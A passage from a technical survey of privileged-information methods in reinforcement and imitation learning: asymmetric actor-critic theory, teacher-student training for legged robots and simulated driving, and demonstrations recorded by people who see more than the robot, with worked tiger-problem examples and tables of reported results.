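*Actor-critic* learning trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return to expect from the current situation. After each step, the algorithm calculates the temporal-difference error,

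$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic had predicted. For example, if the critic's estimate was 5 before the step, the reward was 1 and the estimate is now 6, the error is 2 (ignoring discounting). The actor's parameters then move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\delta_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

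so actions followed by positive errors become more likely. The critic's estimate $V(h_{t+1})$ stands in for the rewards still to come, a shortcut known as bootstrapping, which makes the updates less noisy. The finished system doesn't use the critic at all, so the critic can have inputs that the actor lacks.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the critic the simulator's full state and the actor only camera images. In simulated tasks, such as lifting a block to a target position, this worked much better than giving both networks images. They also trained an expert on the full state until it performed perfectly, then copied it with DAgger. The copy improved faster than the asymmetric method at first, not counting the time spent training the expert, but levelled off below it in every environment.

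They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, five times for each of three tasks. The asymmetric method succeeded every time. The DAgger copy picked up the block three times out of five but never pushed it forward or moved it to a target. The policy whose critic had only images failed all 15 attempts. Even with the asymmetric critic, the arm failed every time when training left out either the random variation in the simulated images or a technique for learning from failed attempts.

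Pinto and colleagues suggest that the copy may have levelled off because its expert used information missing from the images. But Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that each image showed virtually the whole workspace with nothing hidden. Missing information therefore probably explains little of the difference, and these tasks don't show how well a privileged critic works when important facts are hidden.

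### What the state leaves out

The critic in that experiment estimated $V(s)$, the return to expect from a state. Baisero and Amato show that this is the wrong quantity for a learner with a memory. One of their test tasks, Heaven-Hell, is a corridor that forks towards two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. A priest at a third dead end reveals which exit is good. The state consists of the agent's position and the location of the good exit. It doesn't include whether the agent has visited the priest, which determines how well it will do at the fork.

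Baisero and Amato conclude that $V(s)$ is generally not well defined when the policy depends on the history. Defining it would require averaging over all the histories that could have led to the state, but the probability of a history depends on how many steps have passed, and $V(s)$ does not specify a time. The critic still outputs values, but its training target keeps changing with the latest batch of data.

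If the policy reacts only to the latest observation, $V(s)$ is usually well defined but can still be biased, meaning its average over the learner's belief differs from the true value $V(h)$. In one of their examples, the hidden state is good or bad with equal probability and never changes. The good state always produces the signal "good", while the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The learner repeats the latest signal as its action and earns 1 whenever that action is "good".

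With $\gamma = 0.9$, the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 5. After a first signal of "good", the learner's belief in the good state is 2/3, so the state values average 8.33. But the learner is now certain to earn 1 on its next action and earns 5/6 per step on average after that, so the true value is $1 + 0.9 \times 8.33 = 8.5$. The state-only estimate is too low because it averages over signals the learner might have received instead.

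Baisero and Amato also prove that the bias disappears if the policy is reactive and each observation corresponds to exactly one state, though in that case nothing about the state is really hidden.

### The tiger problem

The bias matters most for actions that gather information. In the version of the tiger problem used earlier, the reward is 10 for opening the door to the gold, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening, which reveals where the tiger is. Here the learner can also wait, for a reward of −0.5. Without discounting, a learner that always opens the right door after listening but hardly ever listens has an expected return of about −45 at the start, because it usually opens a door at random, and 10 once it has listened.

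Listening doesn't move the tiger, so $s_{t+1} = s_t$ and a state-only critic gives the same value before and after:

$$\delta_{\text{listen}} = -1 + V(s) - V(s) = -1.$$

This is just the cost of listening, however useful the information is. A critic that receives both history and state can assign −45 before listening and 10 afterwards, so

$$\delta_{\text{listen}} = -1 + V(h',s) - V(h,s) = -1 + 10 + 45 = 54.$$

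| Action at the start | Average error, state-only critic | Average error, history-and-state critic |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | 54 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Open a door at random | 0 | 0 |

With the state-only critic, training makes listening even rarer. This may not happen if the learner already listens in more than about 2% of episodes, because the good returns after listening raise $V(s)$ enough that a blind guess scores below −1. But waiting still scores better than listening, as it did with QMDP.

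Bootstrapping causes the problem. If the algorithm used the actual rewards from the rest of the episode, listening would score $-1 + 10 + 45 = 54$ even with a state-only critic as the baseline. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't bias the update, because the learner's choice of action depends only on its history.

### Why the combined critic is unbiased

Baisero and Amato prove that the combined value has the right average for any policy and any task:

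$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,s)\big].$$

The same holds for the values of individual actions, so the actor's expected update is the same as with a perfect critic that is given only the history. In the tiger problem, opening the left door scores 55 when the tiger is on the right and −55 when it is on the left. The learner can't tell these cases apart, and over many episodes the two updates cancel. Averaging an informed expert's labels over the same cases gives a policy of opening each door half the time. The critic's scores instead average to the expected value of each action, which the learner needs to choose between actions.

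Baisero and Amato suggest that, even if $V(h)$ is already the right target, adding the state helps by making the critic easier to train. A critic given only the history must first learn to summarise a long sequence of observations, and the true state provides a rough summary, like a single draw from the learner's belief. They conjecture that any other state drawn from the belief would work as well.

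They compared three critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each. The state-only critic failed completely on four tasks, including both versions of Heaven-Hell, and did poorly on three others. It was competitive only on a task in which a car searches for a flag, so the bias does not always cause failure. The combined critic was the best or close to it on every task, and only it solved Heaven-Hell. Its estimates at the fork were higher when the agent had already visited the priest, whereas the state-only critic gave the same estimate either way.

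### Limited memory

A learner that acts on a summary $z$ of its history, such as the last few observations, can have the same $z$ after histories that lead to different beliefs about the state. This problem is called aliasing. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares a critic that receives only $z$ with one that also receives the state.

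A critic of $z$ alone has a systematic error, because $z$ doesn't contain everything needed to predict the next summary. Bootstrapping can then settle on the wrong values even with unlimited data. The pair $(s,z)$ does contain enough, so this error disappears from the bound on the critic. A second term disappears from the bound on the policy's shortfall:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\,\big\lVert \hat b_k - b_k\big\rVert_{\text{TV}}\Big].$$

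Here $b_k$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b_k$ is the belief given only the summary, and the norm is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs give to the same event. The expectation is over the behaviour of the best policy $\pi^*$ that uses the same summary.

However, another error may grow. The algorithm has to fit scores that vary with the state using policy features that don't, and this can leave a larger error than with an ordinary critic. The bounds are also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant distance of 0.005 between the two beliefs is enough for the second term to allow the largest possible loss. The theory therefore gives a reason why a privileged critic should help when memory is poor, but it doesn't predict by how much. It also assumes linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the summary.

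### Weighting the critic by the belief

Cai and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the standard asymmetric method can need more than polynomially many episodes, even on γ-observable tasks, in which different beliefs lead to measurably different observations. The method updates the policy only at the histories it has just sampled, so it does limited computation per episode. Finding a good policy takes a great deal of computation, which the method must spread over a great many episodes.

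Their alternative does more computing per episode. It learns an approximate belief $b(z)$ for each short window of observations and actions, and then updates the policy at every possible window at once:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[Q(z,s,a)]\big).$$

In the tiger problem without waiting, suppose the learner initially chooses each of the three actions with probability 1/3, but opens the safe door after listening. Listening then has a value of 9, and opening either door has a value of −45. With $\eta = 0.01$, one update raises the probability of listening to 0.46. The formula values the information correctly because it averages the values of the learner's own policy, whereas QMDP averages those of an agent that can see the state.

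The number of episodes needed is now polynomial for γ-observable tasks, including those in which copying fails, although the computing time remains quasi-polynomial. Cai and colleagues tested the method on random POMDPs with two or three states, where it achieved higher reward than the standard asymmetric method with fewer episodes. They acknowledge that applying it to large problems would take substantial engineering.

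### Partial privilege

A robot's training environment may provide an extra camera or an object detector but not the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the critic can use any signal $i$ that depends on the state, as long as it also receives the history:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[Q^\pi(h,i,a)\big] = Q^\pi(h,a).$$

The signal given to the critic can even be the action that a privileged expert recommends. The learner would end up with an averaged policy if it copied that action, but using the action as an input to the critic causes no bias.

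An unbiased signal can still be useless or distracting. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing signals. The first, run before training, predicts both the return and the signal from the history and action, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are related. If they are, the signal contains information about future reward that the history lacks. The second trains critics with and without the signal and compares how well they predict returns.

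On 12 benchmark tasks, critics with selected signals often matched or beat critics with the full state. In Concentration, a card-matching task, the critic with the full state struggled to learn at all, probably because much of the state was irrelevant. But the full state was slightly better on Heaven-Hell, and an ordinary critic was best on one memory task. A separate artificial task had five hidden features, two of which determined almost all the reward. Critics given those two features along with the learner's own observations reached a total score of 123,000, compared with 119,000 with all five features and 106,000 with no privileged signal. The standard deviations were 16,000 to 18,000, so the small advantage over the full state is not convincing.

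Privileged signals can also serve as prediction targets. In *Informed POMDP*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) train the learner's memory to predict the next reward and the next privileged signal. They prove that if the memory predicts both as well as the full history does, it is sufficient for choosing the best actions. The learner never receives the privileged signal as an input, so it can run when the signal is unavailable.

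They added this objective to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. With joint positions as the signal, the new version outperformed the original in 13 of 18 robot control tasks where the learner could observe only velocities. In 18 tasks with flickering images, it did better in only two. Signals unrelated to the state can slow learning, as can signals that are hard to predict but of little use for the task.

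### The cost of exploration

A critic can evaluate only what the learner tries. In Poisoned Doors, the expert's labels give the learner the code for the lock, but a privileged critic would have no reward to learn from until the learner entered the right code by chance. The 2025 analysis by Lambrechts and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that every policy during training has some chance of reaching all the situations the best policy visits. Cai and colleagues address it by adding exploration bonuses and exploring with policies that have access to the state.

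Exploration can take a lot of trial and error even when nothing important is hidden. On Mu and colleagues' hard tasks, copying an expert beat reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. A critic that receives both history and state avoids the bias of a better-informed expert, but it can't show the learner what to do, which is the expert's main advantage.

### Learning to look on real robots

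Hu and colleagues reduce the amount of exploration by starting from demonstrations, which can be far from optimal. Their method, *asymmetric advantage-weighted regression* (AAWR), copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that a privileged critic scores highly:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(A(s,z,a)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid z)\big], \qquad A(s,z,a) = Q(s,z,a) - V(s,z).$$

The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the average behaviour in the data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. The learner can train on recordings first and then add its own attempts.

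Hu and colleagues state that this objective is equivalent to maximising the average advantage while staying close to the policy that produced the data. The equivalence fails if an action's advantage depends on the hidden state, because the average of an exponential is not the exponential of the average. Suppose that listening and opening each door are equally common at the start of the tiger problem, and that the data show the correct door being opened after listening. Averaging the advantages first would give listening a probability above 0.99 with either $\beta = 10$ or $\beta = 1$. AAWR gives it 0.48 with $\beta = 10$ and 0.27 with $\beta = 1$. Weights can't fall below zero, so when $\beta$ is small, a loss of 100 reduces an action's weight hardly more than a loss of 20 does, and the cases where a blind guess is correct dominate the average. A privileged critic is therefore safe only if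 the algorithm averages its scores before exaggerating the differences between them.

This didn't prevent AAWR from learning to search in the experiments, which covered three simulated tasks and five on real robots. In one simulation, an arm with a camera on its wrist had to find an object and pick it up. A policy trained to imitate a privileged expert levelled off at 80% success. Because the expert went straight to the object, the imitator always went to the centre of the workspace and missed objects in the corners. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100%.

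In the first real task, a robot arm had to pick up a piece of candy using only its joint positions and the candy's initial position. During training, the critic also received estimates of the candy's current position. AAWR succeeded 71% of the time after training on recordings and 89% after a further 1,200 steps of practice. With an ordinary critic, the same method succeeded 62% of the time after training on recordings and 55% after the further practice. Behaviour cloning succeeded 41% of the time.

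In the other four, an arm with a wrist camera searched shelves and cabinets for a toy. The critic received the toy's outline from an object detector. Once the toy was in view, the search policy handed control to π0, a general-purpose robot policy, which tried to grasp it. The table shows how often the grasp succeeded.

| Search method | Bookshelf, first version | Bookshelf, second version | Shelf and cabinet | Three hiding areas |
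|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 44% | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| Same method, ordinary critic | 0% | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| π0 alone | 17% | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| Hand-written exhaustive search | 44% | 22% | 45% | 30% |

The hand-written search matched AAWR on the first bookshelf and beat it on the shelf and cabinet, but it took between 105 and 297 steps on average, compared with 27 to 46 for AAWR.

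The privileged critic made a clear difference in these searches, but Hu and colleagues trained all four search policies on recordings alone. The human demonstrators had already done the searching in those recordings, and the critic helped the learner pick out the useful parts. The simulated search is better evidence that a learner can discover how to search on its own, because there AAWR practiced for up to 900,000 steps after learning from the demonstrations.

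## How well do privileged teachers work for robots and cars?

The best-known early successes of privileged teachers involved a simulated car and two four-legged robots. In each case, the learner's sensors provided most of the teacher's information, either immediately or within a step or two.

### Learning by Cheating

Chen and colleagues gave their driving teacher a map that covered about 38 metres ahead of the car and 19 metres to either side, but nothing behind it. The teacher trained on 100 drives by the autopilot, about four hours in all. The learner predicted the teacher's path in its own camera image, and a fixed geometric formula converted the predicted points into positions on the road.

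Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the training in a town and in weather that the learner had never encountered:

| Training | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copy the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copy the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copy the teacher on the learner's own drives | 64% |
| Copy the teacher on recorded drives, with its answer for every navigation command | 96% |
| Copy the teacher on the learner's own drives, with its answer for every command | 100% |

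The improvement came from using the teacher program to show the learner what to do in situations a recording can't cover, such as after a mistake or under a different command. Putting a teacher between the autopilot and the learner did not help by itself.

The benchmark counted a route as completed if the car reached its goal in time, even if it hit something or ran a red light. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counted as a failure, the learner completed 85% of routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

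The researchers also compared the learner with its teacher on the stricter benchmark, in a newer and harder version of the simulator:

| Traffic | Learner, familiar weather | Teacher, familiar weather | Learner, new weather | Teacher, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Regular | 94% | 95% | 62% | 93% |
| Dense | 51% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

In familiar weather, the learner did about as well as the teacher, so missing information can't have hurt it much. In new weather, it failed on 30% of routes even on empty streets, where there was no traffic that could be hidden from it. This was a perception problem, which more varied training images might solve. In dense traffic, the teacher itself failed more than half the time.

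Chen and colleagues also tried having one network predict the map from the camera image and a second drive using the predicted map. The pair completed at most 65% of routes, because slightly unfamiliar images produced wrong maps. The learner did better when it predicted only the path, which depends on a small part of the map's information.

### Inferring terrain from the legs

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk without cameras. In simulation, the teacher received the ground's height at nine points around each foot, its friction, the forces on the feet and any outside push. The learner received only the last two seconds of the robot's own measurements, such as joint positions and body orientation.

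The teacher learned by reinforcement. Part of its network compressed the terrain information into a short list of numbers $\bar l$, and the rest used this list and the robot's measurements to choose an action $\bar a$. The learner then walked in simulation while the teacher labelled each situation, as in DAgger. It learned to match both the list and the action by minimising

$$\lVert \bar a - a\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l - l\rVert^2.$$

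The learner can infer the terrain because the ground affects how the legs move. If a foot hits a step, the leg stops short of its target, and the joint readings record the difference. The robot then lifts the foot higher on the next stride, a reflex that nobody programmed. The left front foot rose no more than 12.9 cm on flat ground, but up to 22.5 cm after hitting an obstacle, which was enough to clear a 16.8 cm step.

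Lee and colleagues examined what the learner had inferred by training a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the learner's internal signals. When a foot hit a step, the network's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose and became more uncertain. The network could also distinguish a collision with a vertical surface from an ordinary footfall.

Memory mattered most when the robot had to use information from earlier events. Learners with a memory of up to two seconds could climb higher steps than those with only the latest 0.02 seconds. The short-memory learners failed especially often when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already touched. Memory made little difference on uniform slopes. A network with 0.4 seconds of memory learned to walk by copying the teacher, but it never learned to balance when trained by reinforcement learning alone.

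Although the controller trained only on rigid simulated ground, it also worked on mud, snow and loose rubble. In a competition for underground exploration robots, it controlled two ANYmals through four one-hour missions without a fall. But the robot can only sense the ground by touching it, so it walks cautiously, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would walk off a cliff if told to.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

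A year later, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a different way to recover the hidden conditions. Their expert for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, received 17 numbers $e$ describing the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder $\mu$ compressed them into eight numbers $z$, and a base policy $\pi$ chose the action from $z$, the robot's current state $x$ and its previous action:

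$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

The encoder and the policy trained together by reinforcement learning, so the code $z$ could leave out anything that made no difference to how the robot should walk. The researchers then trained an adaptation module $\phi$ to estimate the code from the last half second of states and actions:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2.$$

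This works because the same joint command has a different effect when the robot is carrying a load or slipping. The module was trained on walks guided by its own estimates, including the poor early ones. In use, the robot keeps the expert's policy and replaces the true code with the estimate. Cai and colleagues also combine an estimator with the expert's policy, but their decoder has to recover the exact state.

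In simulated tests, the conditions changed about once a second:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Expert with the true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to cope with all conditions, without a code | 62.4% |
| Estimate the 17 conditions instead of the code | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

RMA therefore came within three points of the expert. Estimating the 17 conditions directly worked much less well, even though they contain more information than the code. Kumar and colleagues point out that different conditions can have identical effects on the robot's sensors. For instance, a heavier load and a weaker motor might both make a leg lag behind its target. The robot doesn't need to tell them apart if the right response is the same.

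The real A1 robot, running RMA, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts, and RMA's estimate of the conditions changed when the feet began to slip. The robot succeeded every time on sand and mud, and 70% of the time on steps down a hiking trail. Some failures came from sudden drops and from rocks that blocked several legs at once.

RMA has a weakness when the history is ambiguous. With squared error, the module's best estimate is the average of the possible codes, but the base policy has trained only with true codes and treats the estimate as exact. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train the base policy further with the imperfect estimates. Using the resulting controller, Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, walked on foam and slippery ground. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using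 Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) also adds reinforcement learning after copying and reports better results from retraining the whole learner than from retraining only the part that chooses actions.

Swamy and colleagues cite both four-legged robots among the successes that their theory of on-policy learning helps to explain. Both learners have a memory, practise on their own mistakes, and can usually recover from the stumble that reveals a step or a slippery patch.

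### LEAD: an expert that suits its learner

In driving, the expert often knows things that the learner has no time to find out. PDM-Lite, a widely used hand-written expert for CARLA, has the exact positions and movements of all nearby road users. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote this expert for a learner with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They addressed three differences between the two:

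- **Visibility.** The new expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car, and stops only for traffic lights that the camera can see. The learner doesn't receive the speed limit, so the expert keeps to the speed of nearby traffic if that is lower.
- **Uncertainty.** PDM-Lite brakes when its exact forecasts predict a collision, so it can drive with small safety margins. The new expert also brakes near visible hazards, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic.
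- **Route.** The expert follows a detailed route, while the learner originally received only one target point, which might be far away or in another lane. Nguyen and colleagues gave it the previous, current and next points. They also removed a small network layer that had used the target only at the last stage of planning, and fed the target in earlier, alongside the sensor data.

They measured the effect with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The changes in the table are cumulative.

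| Change | Routes of about 2 km | Routes of about 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and learner | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| New expert (visibility and uncertainty) | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point used earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing the expert raised the learner's score on the longer routes by 50%, with the same learner and amount of data. The gain was much smaller on short routes, where infractions have less chance to accumulate. The old and new experts both scored 73 on the longer routes. Nguyen and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so the scores don't show which mattered more.

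The route changes only partly address missing information. Using the target point earlier gave the learner no new information, but it raised the score on the longer routes by almost seven points. Adding two more target points raised that score by 1.4, which is within the variation between training runs, although the gain on short routes was clearer.

Better sensors can also narrow the gap. With more training data and cameras on all sides, the learner scored 43 on the longer routes, and adding radar raised this to 52. Radar can measure how fast other vehicles are moving, which the expert knew exactly. The best version, with a larger network, radar and lidar, reached 62, still 11 points below the expert.

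Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning, which gave the learner no practice at returning to the route after a mistake. The gap was much larger on long routes through a town absent from the training data, where the learner scored 4.0 on an adjusted measure and PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Adding the town to the training data raised the learner's score only to 14.7, so unfamiliar streets were not the main problem.

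LEAD's method needs engineers who know what a driver with a limited view should do. Making the expert ignore a light outside the camera's view removes contradictory labels from the data, but the learner still can't tell whether the light is red. The rules for slowing down are hand-written and specific to driving. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same principles would help with learned experts or human drivers.

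The driving results also come from simulation, whereas the walking robots worked outdoors. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated data to improve performance on real driving recordings, but only to train perception. They have not yet shown that the driving learned by imitation works on real roads.

### Copying compared with direct reinforcement learning

A teacher is worth training only if the learner could not do as well without it. Mu and colleagues found that copying a teacher had its main advantage on hard tasks. Copying was clearly better on many of the eight robot-arm and three dexterous-hand tasks, while reinforcement learning from images was slightly better on most of the five locomotion and balancing tasks.

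On the hard tasks, reinforcement learning worked well from the compact state but struggled with images. Mu and colleagues suspect that the noisy feedback from exploration disrupts the image network's training. On a task of turning a pen in the hand, direct reinforcement learning lost some of the skill it had acquired.

How the copying was implemented also mattered. DAgger did much better when it kept the data from earlier rounds than when it trained only on the latest attempts. Mu and colleagues also stopped each round of training once the learner matched the teacher closely enough, to avoid overfitting.

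They recommend copying a teacher if direct reinforcement learning struggles, if engineers already have a policy that works from the state, or if computing time matters most. They recommend training without a teacher if the simulator can't supply a compact state, if reinforcement learning from images is already known to solve the task, or if engineers want a simpler, single-stage process.

However, these tasks mainly test whether a teacher makes it easier to learn from images. Most of the arm tasks had two cameras, and the locomotion tasks supplied three consecutive frames, from which a network can estimate speed. As a result, little important information stayed hidden from the learner for long. When Song and colleagues added random motor noise to make movements less predictable, the advantage shifted towards reinforcement learning.

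### Humanoid robots in 2026

Researchers still use privileged teachers to train humanoid robots, and the learner often has cameras. In *ViLoMan* (2026), the teacher for a Unitree G1 humanoid receives the exact states of objects and a reference motion to follow. The learner receives four consecutive depth images, its joint readings and its previous actions, and copies the teacher in situations that the learner itself reaches. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) trains a learner to copy a teacher using camera images and natural-language instructions, such as to carry a laptop to a desk. A person names the next object and its destination after each stage, so the learner doesn't have to guess the goal. The learner kept the teacher's ability to move several objects in sequence, but the work is an exploratory step towards use on a physical robot.

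Developers disagree about whether to add reinforcement learning to the copying stage. *RPL* (2026) trains a learner that has several depth cameras to copy experts that have exact height maps of different terrains. The learner reached harder terrain of every type by copying alone than by combining copying with reinforcement learning. *RPL* attributes this to less conflict between the updates for different terrains.

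*STRIDER* (2026) combines the two. It argues that most earlier combinations match the teacher's actions one at a time, so its learner also has to infer a code for the coordination behind each action, much as Lee and colleagues' learner had to match the teacher's summary of the terrain. *GuideWalk* (2026) trains a critic on the learner's own returns during the copying stage, so further training can start with both a policy and a matching critic.

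All five projects keep the teacher, so they can't show how well the same robots would do without one. Their choices suggest that these developers mainly ask what to add to copying, rather than whether to copy at all.

### Why some hidden facts are harder to recover

A copied policy can cope with a hidden fact if the learner's sensors pick up the fact's effects before the learner has to act on it. RMA uses half a second of history. In that time, the A1 robot moves about 18 cm at the highest speed its training rewarded, while a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. A robot that slips can often regain its balance, but in Warrington and colleagues' driving task, the child came into view too late for the car to be sure of stopping.

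The learner may be able to infer other facts from their effects. Nearby cars give some indication of the speed limit, which is why LEAD's expert can follow the traffic. They may also stop at a red light that the learner's camera can't see, but the learner doesn't have this clue on an empty road.

Searching is harder than walking because the learner must gather information through actions its teacher doesn't need. A walking robot learns about friction from steps its teacher also takes, but an arm looking for a toy in a cabinet must look in places that an informed teacher would skip. ASTEROID's robot could search for a cube by touch because it had trained on records of its own failed attempts.

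Better sensors can let the learner see in advance what it would otherwise discover too late. Lee and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both proposed adding vision to their blind robots for this reason. A robot with a camera that shows the edge of a cliff can learn to stop there by copying a teacher that knows where the edge is.

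## What happens when a human demonstrator sees more than the robot?

A person demonstrating a task for a robot has two eyes, a sense of touch and a memory of the room, but the recording contains only what the robot's sensors pick up. How much is missing depends on how the person demonstrates.

In remote control, or *teleoperation*, an operator moves the real robot with hand controllers, a joystick or a pair of "leader" arms whose movements the robot copies. The operator often stands nearby and watches directly. Other systems show the operator the robot's own camera images on a screen or in a headset. *Open-TeleVision* (2024) uses a headset with a separate image for each eye. A person can also demonstrate without a robot by carrying a copy of its gripper. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) credits this approach to UMI, the Universal Manipulation Interface, a printed gripper with a wide-angle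 camera at the wrist. Software later works out the hand's path from the video.

| Method | What the person perceives | What the recording may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control in direct view | The whole scene, in depth and with sound | Anything outside the robot's cameras or hidden from them |
| Remote control through the robot's cameras | The robot's images | The operator's memory of the room |
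| Hand-held gripper | The whole scene, plus weight and contact | Touch, and anything the wrist camera misses |

With any of these methods, the person may also know things that no sensor shows, such as which drawer the cup is in. A drop-off bin leaves UMI's view once the hand lifts or turns, even with a 155° lens (*A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need*, 2026), but the person still knows where the bin is.

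Sometimes the person has less information than the robot could have. *DexterityGen* (2025) notes that remote operators get little touch feedback, so they struggle to judge grip and friction. *ACE-F* (2025) gave operators force feedback in a simulated lifting task, and the policy trained on their demonstrations did better, possibly because their actions were more consistent.

### Reaches with no visible cause

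Suppose a mug stands behind a cereal box, near the left end in 70% of demonstrations and near the right end in the rest. The operator can see the mug from the side and reaches straight round the correct end of the box. The robot's wrist camera shows only the box at first, so the recordings begin with identical images followed by different reaches.

The copy averages these reaches and goes left 70% of the time, wherever the mug is, so it picks the correct side with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Always going left would be right 70% of the time, and raising the wrist to look over the box first would be right every time. After a wrong choice, the robot faces an empty patch of table that appears in none of the demonstrations.

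*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) tested a similar case on a real two-armed robot. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways, trained a general-purpose robot policy, π0.5, on each set and ran 30 trials per set.

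| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the scene and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, and leaned the robot over to look before choosing | 100% | 60% |

Matching the views made little difference by itself, because the operator still acted on information the robot lacked. The robot chose the correct arm reliably only when the demonstrations included looking. Assuming the wrong arm always led to failure, the robot completed 67%, 75% and 60% of the trials in which it chose correctly. Including looking in the demonstrations therefore seems to have corrected the robot's choice of arm but not improved its grasping and placing.

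### Blindfolded experts

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the demonstrators but not from the learner. Their first experiments used two video games: Maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and Heist, in which the player also needs keys to open coloured locks. Ordinary demonstrators could see the whole level, while "blindfolded" ones could see only their immediate surroundings. The recordings contained the full image in both cases.

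The ordinary players took an average of 29 steps to finish a maze, and the blindfolded players took 52 because they had to explore. Zisselman and colleagues trained a network with a memory to imitate each group, using 20 demonstrations from each of 200 levels. Both networks did almost perfectly on those levels. On new levels, the network that imitated the blindfolded players kept improving with training, while the other network's score slowly declined.

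Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, so they also provide more data. To control for this in the maze task, the researchers trained one learner on 2,000 blindfolded demonstrations and another on 4,600 ordinary ones, which contained about the same number of steps. The learner trained on ordinary demonstrations still overfitted to its training levels.

They then had people use a robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shapes. For the blindfolded operators, software covered the hole in the camera images, so they had to try different positions and angles. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the images instead. The table shows success rates after training on a square and a star, with 400 demonstrations in each condition.

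| What the operators saw | Operators | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Light noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Medium noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Covering the hole raised success on the new shapes from below about 20% to almost 100%. It also helped on the training shapes, which Zisselman and colleagues attribute to the operators' practice at coping with errors. Heavy noise made the operators fail often, and the robot learned much less from their demonstrations. The peg experiments did not control for the length of demonstrations, although blindfolded operators took up to 2.8 times as many steps on some shapes.

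The theoretical argument bounds how much reward the copy $\hat\pi$ loses on average compared with the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound is

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

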